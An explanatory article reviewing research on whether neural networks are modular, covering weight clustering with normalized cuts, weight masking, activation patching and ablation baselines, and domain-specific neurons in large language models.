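# Are neural networks modular? The evidence from weights, tasks and stored facts

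## What it means for a neural network to be modular

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which training sets through many small corrections. Engineers write the training procedure, but nobody decides in advance which weights will do what. A modular system has parts that work largely on their own. For example, a mechanic can replace a car's battery without touching the brakes. Whether trained networks have such parts is an empirical question, and the published answers conflict partly because researchers use "modular" for several different properties.

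If a network had separable parts, people could inspect them one at a time, which is why Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for such parts in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. People could also repair them one at a time. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) point out in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* that when two functions use disjoint sets of weights, changing one function's weights leaves the other alone. A developer could then more easily remove a dangerous ability from a language model or correct one outdated fact. However, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that finding and confirming a mechanism does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour it produces.

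### Neurons, layers and transformers

A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function to produce its activation. A common choice of function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Weights stay fixed once training ends, whereas activations change with every input, so a test based only on weights can give a different result from one based on activations. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. In the simplest design, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next.

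Large language models use a design called the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, meaning an ordered list of numbers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the length of this list in the original transformer as 512. Every layer then adds to the vector twice. Attention comes first: it takes a weighted sum of information from other positions in the text and adds it to the vector at the current position. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", attention at "it" can draw heavily on "chicken" and "road". Next comes the MLP layer, which processes each position separately. With *h* for the vector at one position, and leaving out a rescaling step, a layer computes:

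*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h* and the vectors at other positions)

*h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*), where MLP(*h′*) = *W*₂ σ(*W*₁*h′* + *b*₁) + *b*₂

Here *W*₁ and *W*₂ are tables of weights, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are constant offsets, and σ is the nonlinear function. In the original transformer, *W*₁ expands the 512 numbers to 2,048 hidden units and *W*₂ brings them back to 512. When researchers count or remove "neurons" in a language model, they usually mean these hidden units.

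Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a shared vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. What one layer adds stays available to every later layer until something cancels it. Neurons have to share the stream's dimensions, since an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons have added to the stream for each of its dimensions.

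Engineers build transformers by stacking identical blocks of attention and MLP layers, so transformers are modular in that sense. The open question is about divisions that training produces within and across those blocks.

Neurons may also be the wrong units to group, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things, such as city names, date formats and programming-language tokens (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which causes some interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates this in small networks. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, since neurons can come to respond to unrelated things in other ways.

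### Three properties that share a name

**Structural modularity** is defined by the weights alone, without reference to any data or task. A network is structurally modular if its neurons fall into groups, with weights that are large in absolute value within each group and small between groups.

A network is **functionally modular** if different tasks depend on different weights or neurons, so that removing the parts one task uses doesn't impair the others. Csordás and colleagues adopted this kind of definition because earlier work on clusters had left it unclear whether the clusters had specific functions. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) also makes a functional claim, about neurons for language and for three kinds of reasoning.

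**Localization** means identifying the components responsible for a given behaviour or fact, which is narrower than showing that a network is modular. A researcher might find the neurons behind one behaviour in a network that has no general division into parts, and those neurons might also serve many other behaviours.

An invented network, small enough to check by hand, shows that a network can have some of these properties without others. It has two inputs, *a* and *b*, two hidden ReLU neurons, *p* and *q*, and two outputs, *A* and *B*. One task is to return the absolute value of *a* at output *A*, and the other is to copy *b* to output *B*. Only one task runs at a time, and the other task's input stays at zero.

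| Task | Weights into the hidden neurons | Weights out of the hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of *a* | *a*→*p*: +1, *a*→*q*: −1 | *p*→*A*: +1, *q*→*A*: +1 |
| Copy of *b* | *b*→*p*: +1, *b*→*q*: −1 | *p*→*B*: +1, *q*→*B*: −1 |

When input *a* is −3, neuron *p* gives 0, neuron *q* gives 3, and output *A* is 3. When input *b* is −3, the hidden neurons give the same two numbers, but output *B* is −3. Each task uses four weights, and the two tasks share none, so deleting all four weights of one task leaves the other perfect. The network is therefore functionally modular by a test on weights.

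The network's graph has no clusters, because all eight weights have the same absolute value and both hidden neurons connect to every input and output. Any split of the six neurons into two groups of three cuts at least four of the eight connections. A test on neurons gives yet another answer, because deleting *p* makes both tasks fail on every positive number. Csordás and colleagues make the same point about real networks, where several computations can share neurons that act only as wires, while the weights stay separate.

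Experiments have also found the opposite mismatch, where the connections are modular but the modules don't specialize. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) trained networks made of two groups of 100 neurons, with each group receiving its own handwritten digit. The network had to return one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise, so the groups needed to exchange only one bit, whether a digit was odd. They varied the number of connections between the groups and scored how modular the connections were on a scale with a maximum of 0.5 for two equal groups. At 0.35, or about 18% of the possible connections between groups, the groups showed little or no specialization in their own digits. On two of the three measures of specialization, it began to rise only above 0.49.

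Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found the same pattern with 25 neurons per group, where specialization was still weak at scores above 0.4. These results show that function can't be inferred from structure alone, but they come from toy networks and don't show how often the two mismatch in a language model.

To illustrate localization, we can treat a single response of the invented network, "−1 at input *a* gives 1 at output *A*", as a stored fact. Suppose we add a second layer with one ReLU neuron, *r*, that takes its input from *a* and adds its output to *A*, much as a late transformer layer can use the original token and add to the running sum. Both of *r*'s weights start at zero, so the first layer alone produces the response at run time. Copying the activations of *p* and *q* from a run on 5 into a run on −1 changes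 the answer from 1 to 5, while removing *r* has no effect.

Yet an edit to the second layer can change the fact. Setting *a*→*r* to −1 and *r*→*A* to +1 makes the network answer 2 for −1, with the unintended effect that it also answers 4 for −2. A language model can behave in a similar way. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares, layer by layer, where two models recall facts and where edits to those facts work best. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in layers well past those that mattered most for recall.

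### What interventions can show

To get beyond the bare graph, researchers interfere with a network and watch the output.

Ablation removes a component or replaces its activation, typically with zero or with its average over many inputs. If performance on a task then falls sharply, the network needed that component for the task under those conditions. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before it, so a fall from 80% accuracy to 20% scores 0.75. The experimenter also has to measure other tasks, because the score alone cannot show that the component is specific to one task. Deleting *p* above, for example, damages two.

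Disabling a component may have little or no effect even when the component is important, because networks contain backups. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes attention components that take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones, and cites a measurement in which the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another, which allows a more controlled experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one MLP layer. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, replace that layer's output with the saved one, and check whether the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". They repeat this for each layer. Since the two prompts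 differ only in the landmark, the experiment identifies components that handle the landmark but not those that handle English grammar. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt identifies components that handle language instead. The results may not hold for other prompts.

The direction of patching also matters, because patching in only one direction can miss part of a mechanism. Copying a component's activations from a normal run into a corrupted one (a run on an altered prompt) tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer, and the reverse tests whether it is necessary. If an answer requires two components together, restoring only one does not recover the answer, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one recovers the answer, but corrupting one has no effect.

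It is also hard to tell from patching whether a layer stores a fact or only passes it on. An activation copied from a late layer of a normal run already contains the results of the earlier layers, so it can restore "Rome" even if the fact is stored in an earlier layer.

In weight masking, the researcher freezes the weights' values and trains on/off switches to find a small subset that still performs a chosen task. If one is found, it is sufficient for the task. Inverting the switches, so that only the other weights remain, tests whether the rest of the network can perform the task without it. Csordás and colleagues note that inversion is informative only about weights that the tasks do not share. Because the search is itself a form of training, its success may not reflect what the network had already learned. Béna and Goodman caution that masks can find high-performing subnetworks even in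 networks with random weights.

Editing changes a model's weights so that its answers change from then on. A successful edit shows that changing the chosen weights can control the answer, but the answer may not have been stored there, as the example of neuron *r* shows. The edit's success also doesn't show what else changed. In the invented network, anyone who checked only the response to −1 would have called the edit a success.

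### Why every result needs a baseline

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found brain regions whose signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. In one demonstration, a simple classifier used the activations of an untrained language model with random weights to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative, with better than trivial accuracy. This would have suggested a discovery if compared with coin-flipping, but not if compared with the same classifier's accuracy on a random network.

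A baseline shows what a measure would give without the claimed structure, and each kind of modularity needs its own. Uneven weights produce some clustering however they are arranged, so Filan and colleagues compare each trained network with copies whose weights they have shuffled within each layer. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one instead tests whether training increased the clustering. A network can become more clustered during training and still be no more clustered than its shuffled copies.

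Claims about what a group of neurons does can reflect the method of measurement rather than the network. Béna and Goodman first considered retraining only the output stage of each group to see which digits the group could recognise. Retraining worked very well even when the group's recurrent weights were random, so it could not show what those weights had learned. The measure became informative only after they passed each group's output through a bottleneck of five neurons.

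An ablation experiment needs a control that removes the same number of components. Barez and colleagues recommend choosing these at random and comparing the damage. If ablating 1,000 selected neurons cuts accuracy from 80% to 20%, and ablating 1,000 random ones cuts it to 25%, the selected neurons matter only slightly more than random ones.

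## Do trained weights form clusters?

Filan and colleagues tested image classifiers for structural modularity, which depends only on the weights. They turned each network into a graph, divided its neurons into groups and measured how much connection strength crossed between groups.

### Measuring clusters in a graph

Each neuron, including the input pixels and the outputs, becomes a node in a graph. Edges connect neurons in adjacent layers, and each edge's strength is the absolute value of the network's weight between the two neurons. Positive and negative weights of the same size therefore count equally. The graph leaves out the network's constant offsets. In a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters over an image, each node is a channel, which is one filter's output across the whole image.

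A good division keeps the strong edges inside groups. For a group *X*, let *W*(*X*, rest) be the total weight of the edges that leave the group. Let vol(*X*) be the total edge weight attached to the group's neurons, so that an edge inside the group counts twice. The normalized cut, or n-cut, adds up the ratio of the two over all *k* groups:

n-cut = *W*(*X*₁, rest)/vol(*X*₁) + … + *W*(*X*ₖ, rest)/vol(*X*ₖ)

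A lower n-cut means clearer clusters. Dividing by volume keeps the measure from favoring cuts that split off one weakly connected neuron. A group of one neuron gets a ratio of 1, the worst possible, because all of its edges leave the group.

For example, a layer might have two inputs and two outputs, with weights of 0.9 connecting input 1 to output 1 and input 2 to output 2, and weights of 0.1 connecting the other two pairs. The best division groups each input with the output it connects to most strongly. Two edges of 0.1 leave each group, so *W* is 0.2. Each neuron's edges total 1, so each group's volume is 2 and its ratio is 0.1. Adding the two ratios gives an n-cut of 0.2. If all four weights are 0.5, the same division gives each group a *W* of 1 and a ratio of 0.5, so the n-cut is 1.0.

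The n-cut divided by the number of groups is roughly the share of a group's edge weight that crosses its boundary. That share is 10% in the layer with uneven weights and 50% in the layer with equal weights.

A real network can be divided in too many ways to try them all, so Filan and colleagues use an approximation called spectral clustering. It starts from the matrix *I* − *D*⁻¹*A*, where *A* holds the edge weights and *D* holds each neuron's total edge weight. The 12 eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give each neuron 12 coordinates, and strongly connected neurons tend to land near each other. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the neurons into 12 groups based on these coordinates.

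For the baseline, they make 50 copies of the trained network, shuffle the weights within each layer, and cluster the copies in the same way. Each layer keeps the same weights, so any difference in n-cut between the trained network and the copies comes from how training arranged the weights. In the small layer above, a third of shuffles keep the two strong weights on separate neurons, and the n-cut is again 0.2. In the rest, the two strong weights share a neuron, and the best division has an n-cut of about 1.05.

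### Results for image classifiers

The main experiments used MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. After ordinary training, Filan and colleagues pruned the networks by deleting the smallest weights until 90% were zero. They included pruning because pressure to use few connections may explain why biological networks are modular. They also trained some networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step.

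Each of the five pruned networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffles, with an average of 8.88 against 9.18. With dropout, this was again true of all five networks, and the gap widened to 8.35 against 9.25. The wider gap is surprising because dropout should encourage a neuron to spread its weight over many others in case some are missing.

The gaps are about 10 and 23 times the standard deviation of the shuffles, so chance can't explain them, but they are small in absolute terms. Dividing by 12, the number of groups, shows that about 74% of edge weight crosses group boundaries, or 70% with dropout, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. Sorting neurons into 12 equal groups at random would leave about 92% crossing. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the precursor of this work, describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

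| Network | N-cut, trained | N-cut, shuffled | Edge weight crossing, trained and shuffled | Networks that beat all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74%, 77% | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, pruned, dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70%, 77% | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, pruned, L1 penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 84%, 23% | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 87%, 84% | 0 of 5 |
| VGG (a larger CNN), pruned, dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 53%, 66% | 5 of 5 |
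| ResNet-50, not pruned | 4.125 | 4.185 | 34.4%, 34.9% | 1 of 1 |

The MLPs and the small CNN in this table were trained on MNIST, and the VGG on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. ResNet-50 is one of six published networks for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. All six had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies, but some margins were tiny. ResNet-50's was half a percentage point of edge weight. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut of the six, 2.906, but its shuffled copies averaged 2.938. Nearly all of its clustering comes from its architecture, because shuffling weights within layers preserves its parallel branches.

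Other networks failed the test. None of 40 small pruned CNNs, across two datasets and four training methods, was more clustered than all its shuffled copies. Nor was any MNIST network trained with an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the weights. The pruned L1 networks were far less clustered than their shuffled copies. Shuffling such a sparse graph probably breaks it into disconnected fragments, which are easy to separate, whereas a working network has to keep its surviving weights connected. In the precursor's experiments on CIFAR-10 without dropout, only one of ten MLPs was more clustered than all its shuffled copies, and five were less clustered than all of theirs.

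The number of groups matters too. Results with 4, 7 and 10 groups resembled those with 12, but with two groups none of 40 MLPs beat its shuffles. On MNIST without dropout, the trained networks scored 0.333 and the shuffles 0.330. A layered network has an obvious split between early and late layers that needs no special arrangement of weights. If weights averaged the same size in every layer, cutting these MLPs between their first and second hidden layers would score about 0.34. The two-way test may therefore detect little more than the layers.

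Where clusters appear, they seem to come from learning something, and more training steps alone don't produce them. Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks could not memorize the labels, and after pruning they scored 9.34 against 9.33 for their shuffles. Training for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 20 made no difference. With only 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorized the labels, and all ten were more clustered than their shuffles, scoring 8.75 against 9.15. Dropout made memorization much harder, limiting average training accuracy to 21%. Six of those ten networks were still more clustered than their shuffles, so clustering was less closely linked to memorization with dropout.

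Clusters may form when a task has parts that the network can compute separately. To test this, Filan and colleagues put two digits side by side in one image. In one version the digits matched and the network had to name them. In the other they differed, and the network had to add them and give the last digit of the sum, which favors reading each half separately. After pruning, the adding networks were more clustered than their shuffled versions by 0.72, and the naming networks by only 0.11. But a related prediction failed. If different regions handled different kinds of input, training on a mixture of digits and line-counting images should have produced clearer clusters than training on either alone. Instead, the n-cuts fell between those of the two separate tasks.

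### Whether the clusters have distinct jobs

A cluster in a graph need not do anything distinctive. Béna and Goodman had already built networks with strongly separated groups that barely specialized. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), including several of the researchers behind the clustering work, addressed this objection in a follow-up, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They divided each cluster by layer and compared every piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

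The researchers first deleted each cluster and measured the fall in accuracy. Their main statistic averages the negative logarithm of each cluster's rank among random groups, so a few clusters whose deletion is very damaging can raise it a lot. It would be about 0.98 if clusters were no different from random groups. For clusters found from the weights of the whole network, it ranged from 1.29 to 2.54 across five kinds of network, so unusually many clusters were important.

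Hod and colleagues also compared the average damage across clusters with the damage for random groups of neurons, where a score of 1 means the two are equal. Two of the five kinds of network scored above 1, with the highest score, 1.21, for VGG-16 on ImageNet. The other three scored below 1, including the VGG trained on CIFAR-10, which scored only 0.68. In those three, the method found some important clusters, but many others mattered less than a random group of neurons.

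Hod and colleagues tested whether the neurons in a cluster respond to related things by optimizing an image to excite the whole cluster as strongly as possible. If one image can excite all the neurons, they probably detect related features. In two ImageNet networks, the weight-based clusters responded roughly a tenth more strongly than random groups of neurons, but in the CIFAR-10 VGG they responded less strongly. The clusters showed almost no sign of specializing by class. Deleting one tended to spread the damage more evenly over the classes than deleting random neurons did.

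This partly answers the objection by showing that clustering can pick out groups worth studying, which is the use Hod and colleagues recommend. It doesn't identify what any group does or test whether the network can still do other tasks without that group. Doing so would mean starting from separate tasks, as Csordás and colleagues do with weight masks.

### Larger models and the problem of attention

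The graph method doesn't transfer easily to transformers. In an MLP, the connection between two neurons is one fixed number, but in attention the model computes the strength of the link between two positions afresh for each input. The size of the graph also depends on the number of tokens, as a 2022 blog post, *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, points out. More tokens mean more links, and a single token can attend only to itself. The residual stream complicates the graph further by connecting every layer to all later ones. The post instead looked for patterns in the activations of OPT, a family of language models from Meta, and found no strong evidence for or against modularity.

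One way to avoid the problem is to study one weight matrix at a time. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) groups a matrix's inputs and outputs into *k* clusters and computes the share of squared weight that stays inside them. The small layer with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would score 0.99, because squaring shrinks the weak weights far more than the strong ones. Random clusters score 1/*k* on average.

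By this measure, Golechha and colleagues found the clusters in pretrained networks "highly enmeshed". A CNN trained on CIFAR-10 scored about 0.6 with two clusters, where chance is 0.5. Pythia-70m, a small language model, also scored 0.60 with two clusters, but with four it scored 0.24, just below the chance level of 0.25. The 0.24 partly reflects the search method, since at least one division into four clusters must score 0.25 or higher. These results don't contradict those of Filan and colleagues, who compared networks with shuffled weights rather than random clusters, because a network can be more clustered than its shuffled versions and still be too entangled to separate.

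Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, offers a partial way to include attention. The graph ignores what attention does on any particular text and records only which components could communicate through the residual stream. If one component writes to the stream through a matrix *W*, and a later one reads from it through a matrix *R*, the strength of their connection is:

*C* = ‖*RW*‖ / (‖*R*‖ ‖*W*‖)

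Here ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two neurons, *C* is the absolute cosine between the direction one writes in and the direction the other reads from. It is 0 when the second neuron reads none of what the first writes. If the directions were random, *C*² would average exactly 1/*d* in a stream with *d* dimensions, so 1/*d* can serve as a baseline for every connection without any shuffling.

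Attention layers consist of several parallel heads, each with its own weights. Wang finds that 70 to 89% of head pairs are coupled clearly more strongly or more weakly than chance would predict. The heads also form communities, one of which contains all five heads known to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Ablating that community destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy in this way. This is good evidence that a graph made only from weights can reveal a group that matters for a known function. Functional modularity would also require other abilities to survive the ablation. The graph also shows possible channels, some of which a model may never use.

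Much larger language models have communities of a different kind. Bhandari, Chen and Gao studied Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna, models with about 7 billion weights, in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025). Their "modules" are whole weight matrices, whose boundaries the architecture fixes before training. They pruned each model separately for 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and recorded how much of each matrix survived. ChatGPT labelled the skills that the questions required. Two matrices were strongly linked if they mattered for the same skills, so the links depend on the tasks and ChatGPT's labels as well as on the weights.

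The resulting communities had distinct mixtures of skills, but the groupings did not match standard categories such as memory or social cognition. Bhandari and colleagues then trained only the community associated with a set of skills further, a process called fine-tuning. This changed the weights more than fine-tuning randomly chosen matrices did, but it did not clearly improve accuracy more. Fine-tuning every matrix worked best. If each community held its skills separately, fine-tuning it alone should have had a clearer advantage.

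*The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, by Deng and Jin, reports modular communities in two small Gemma 3 models. However, its graphs link features that are active together on the same text, so they don't show which weights connect those features.

### Training for clusters and sparse weights

If ordinary training leaves networks entangled, a developer could try to train separate parts from the start. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags before training, then weakened the connections between neurons with different tags and strengthened the rest. After normal training and pruning, MNIST MLPs had an n-cut of 5.75, against 9.20 for their shuffled versions, with no loss of accuracy. The share of edge weight crossing boundaries fell to 48%. The same method had little effect on CNNs, and none of the pruned CNNs had a lower n-cut than its shuffled versions.

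Filan and colleagues also tried a penalty that rewards clustering throughout training. In small pruned MLPs, it lowered the n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, while test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Doubling all the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving all the weights out of it can change the n-cut, even though the network's function stays the same. Training could therefore lower the n-cut without separating the neurons into clusters, so they rescaled the neurons after every step to prevent this.

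Golechha and colleagues add a training reward for the share of squared weight that lies inside clusters. With four clusters, two passes of further training raised that share from 0.24 to 0.97 in Pythia-70m. In the CIFAR-10 network, the smallest circuits that could still recognize each class had 61% more parameters on average without the reward than with it. The connections that the reward discourages make up less than 0.4% of that network's parameters, so deleting them can't account for the difference.

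But the clusters didn't specialize any more than those in ordinary networks. In the CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, but clusters in the unmodified network also specialized in particular classes. In a version of Gemma trained on chemistry questions, neither the clustered model nor the ordinary one specialized much by topic, and the clustered model performed worse. Golechha and colleagues suggest that they may have looked for specialization at the wrong level of detail. For now, their results give developers smaller circuits to examine, but no reason to expect a dangerous skill to be confined to one removable cluster.

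Sparse training removes connections without choosing groups in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) kept as few as one weight in 1,000. The circuits they found for simple coding tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss, but they consider such models too inefficient to reach frontier capabilities. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sampled nonzero weights and looked for short descriptions that reliably predicted where each weight matters. They found such descriptions for about 15% and 10% of the sampled weights in two sparse transformers, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones.

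## Do different tasks use different weights and neurons?

Tests of functional modularity start from tasks and look for the weights or neurons that each one needs. Csordás and colleagues did this for individual weights by weight masking, which takes five steps:

1. Train the network on all the tasks, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight a number *l*, which sets the probability of keeping that weight to 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˡ). The probability starts at 0.9.
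3. Run examples of one task through the network, switching weights off at random according to these probabilities. Adjust the *l* values to reduce the task's error plus a penalty, α times the sum of all the *l* values, which pushes the search to drop weights the task can do without.
4. Keep every weight whose probability ends above one half and delete the rest. This on/off pattern is the task's mask.
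5. Invert the mask, so that only the other weights remain, and test every task again.

The masks contain only zeros and ones, because a mask that could rescale weights might change what the network computes. If the penalty strength, α, is too low, masks keep unnecessary weights and tasks seem to share more weights than they do. Csordás and colleagues set α by training a mask on the full problem and raising α until accuracy began to fall.

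They look for two properties. **Specialization** means that a network uses different weights for different functions. **Reuse** means that it uses the same weights each time it performs the same function. A computer program that calls one multiplication routine from ten places has both properties.

### A network that learned addition twice

To test specialization, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input indicated which one to perform. To test reuse, they trained networks to compute *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair, so a network could have used one adder for both sums. They used an MLP and an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input over several time steps.

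| Weights removed | Network | Accuracy on that task | Accuracy on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | MLP | 13% | 69% |
| Addition | LSTM | 2% | 6% |
| Multiplication | MLP | 17% | 20% |
| Multiplication | LSTM | 2% | 1% |
| Pair 1 (*a* + *b*) | MLP | 20% | 94% |
| Pair 1 (*a* + *b*) | LSTM | 2% | 100% |
| Pair 2 (*c* + *d*) | MLP | 21% | 92% |
| Pair 2 (*c* + *d*) | LSTM | 2% | 99% |

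Without the weights for pair 1, the LSTM scored 2% on pair 1, close to the 1% expected from guessing, and 100% on pair 2. Removing a shared adder would have ruined both sums, so the LSTM had learned addition twice. This is good evidence for separate parts, since removing the weights for either pair doesn't harm the other sum. It is also evidence against reusable modules, because the network divided its weights by where the numbers came in and went out, even though both parts do the same job.

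Addition and multiplication were harder to separate, even though they are different functions. Their masks overlapped less in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers, which Csordás and colleagues take as evidence of some bias towards specialization. But removing one operation's weights usually ruined the other as well. Across the two experiments, weight sharing was more closely related to whether the tasks used the same inputs and outputs than to how similar their functions were.

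The method can detect reuse. When Csordás and colleagues copied one pair's input and output weights to the other, the masks showed almost complete sharing in the hidden layers. A more serious worry is that cutting a pair's own input and output connections would be enough to disable it. To test this, they inverted the LSTM's mask for pair 1 in the hidden layers only and kept the input and output weights that the full problem needs. Accuracy was 16% on pair 1 and 97% on pair 2, so the separation extends to the hidden layers.

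When they instead left the input and output layers complete, networks with inverted hidden layers scored about 90% on both pairs. The hidden layers apparently contained spare subnetworks that could also add. So a mask identifies one set of weights that is enough for a task, but there may be others.

Csordás and colleagues found a similar lack of reuse on harder problems. They trained networks on all kinds of commands from SCAN, a dataset in which a network must translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions. They then trained masks on a restricted set of commands that still illustrated every rule. The weights the masks kept did much worse on the combinations left out, so the networks had relied on weights specific to those combinations. On the Mathematics Dataset, a collection of school-level problems, networks with masks trained on easy questions lost accuracy on hard questions of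 the same type.

Image classifiers did have specialized weights. For each class in CIFAR-10, removing the weights that only that class needed cut accuracy on that class by 40 to 60% and had little effect on the other classes. Without the airplane weights, the network tended to label airplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues found almost no such specialization by class in the clusters of neurons they studied, so searching over single weights can find specialized parts that grouping neurons misses.

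### Four domains in large language models

Han and colleagues looked for specialized neurons in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. They chose 46 tasks in four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

Each task consists of paired prompts that differ in one detail, which changes the correct answer. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", for example, and "The key on the table" with "is". To find the neurons behind the difference, Han and colleagues used attribution patching, which gives each MLP neuron *i* a score:

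attribution*ᵢ* = (*zᵢ*, original − *zᵢ*, alternative) × ∂*L*/∂*zᵢ*

Here *zᵢ* is the neuron's activation at the last token before the answer, and *L* measures how strongly the model favors the original answer over the alternative. The first factor is large if the neuron responds to the changed detail, and the second is large if *L* depends on the neuron. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second, and each unit of activation adds 0.1 to *L*, its score is 0.15. The score estimates the effect of patching the neuron, assuming that the effect is proportional to the change in activation. This method is fast because one calculation scores all of a model's 1.3 to 2.5 million neurons.

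Han and colleagues summed each neuron's scores over all of a task's pairs and kept the top 0.1% of neurons. They measured the overlap of two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. This means a task shares about 23% of its list with another task in its domain and about 6% with a task outside it. Random lists would share only about 0.1%, so the domains are distinct but not fully separate. When the researchers clustered the tasks by overlap alone, the groups matched the four domains well, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

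They then tested the neurons by ablation. While a model worked on one task, they replaced the activations of a different task's top neurons with the values from the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Number of tasks | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
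|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning dominates the headline figure because it supplies about two thirds of the same-domain pairs. The average of the four domains is about 19 points. The difference between the two columns was not statistically significant for social reasoning.

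The size of these drops also depends on the type of ablation. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from the alternative prompt pushes the model towards the wrong answer, which is harsher than removing information. In Qwen2.5-32B, the drop within formal reasoning was 32.9 points with this method but 8.0 when Han and colleagues set the neurons to their average activation. For physical reasoning, the drops were 14.9 and 1.8 points. The drop outside the domain was under one point, so the neurons are still selective, but the models keep most of their performance without them.

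The separation is clearest among the highest-scoring neurons. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across domains for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%. Ablating the top 5% in Qwen2.5-32B lowered performance by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them. The models seem to have a few specialized neurons and many more that contribute a little to several domains.

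### Whether the prompts create the pattern

Neuron overlap between tasks in the same domain might reflect shared vocabulary in the prompts, since physical problems often mention materials and social ones feelings. Han and colleagues tested this by clustering the tasks by text similarity. Clusters from the best of four similarity measures matched the four domains with a score of 0.39, compared with 0.78 for clusters based on neuron overlap. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after they accounted for text similarity, although the effect was weakest with the best measure.

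Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters that can do the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across them, but only 1.6 times when language was left out. They conclude that the organization depends on the model being able to solve the tasks. This suggests that the prompts alone don't produce the pattern, but GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer for both prompts in a reasoning pair, so there was little difference to measure. It is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models. An untrained copy of one of the large models would be a better baseline.

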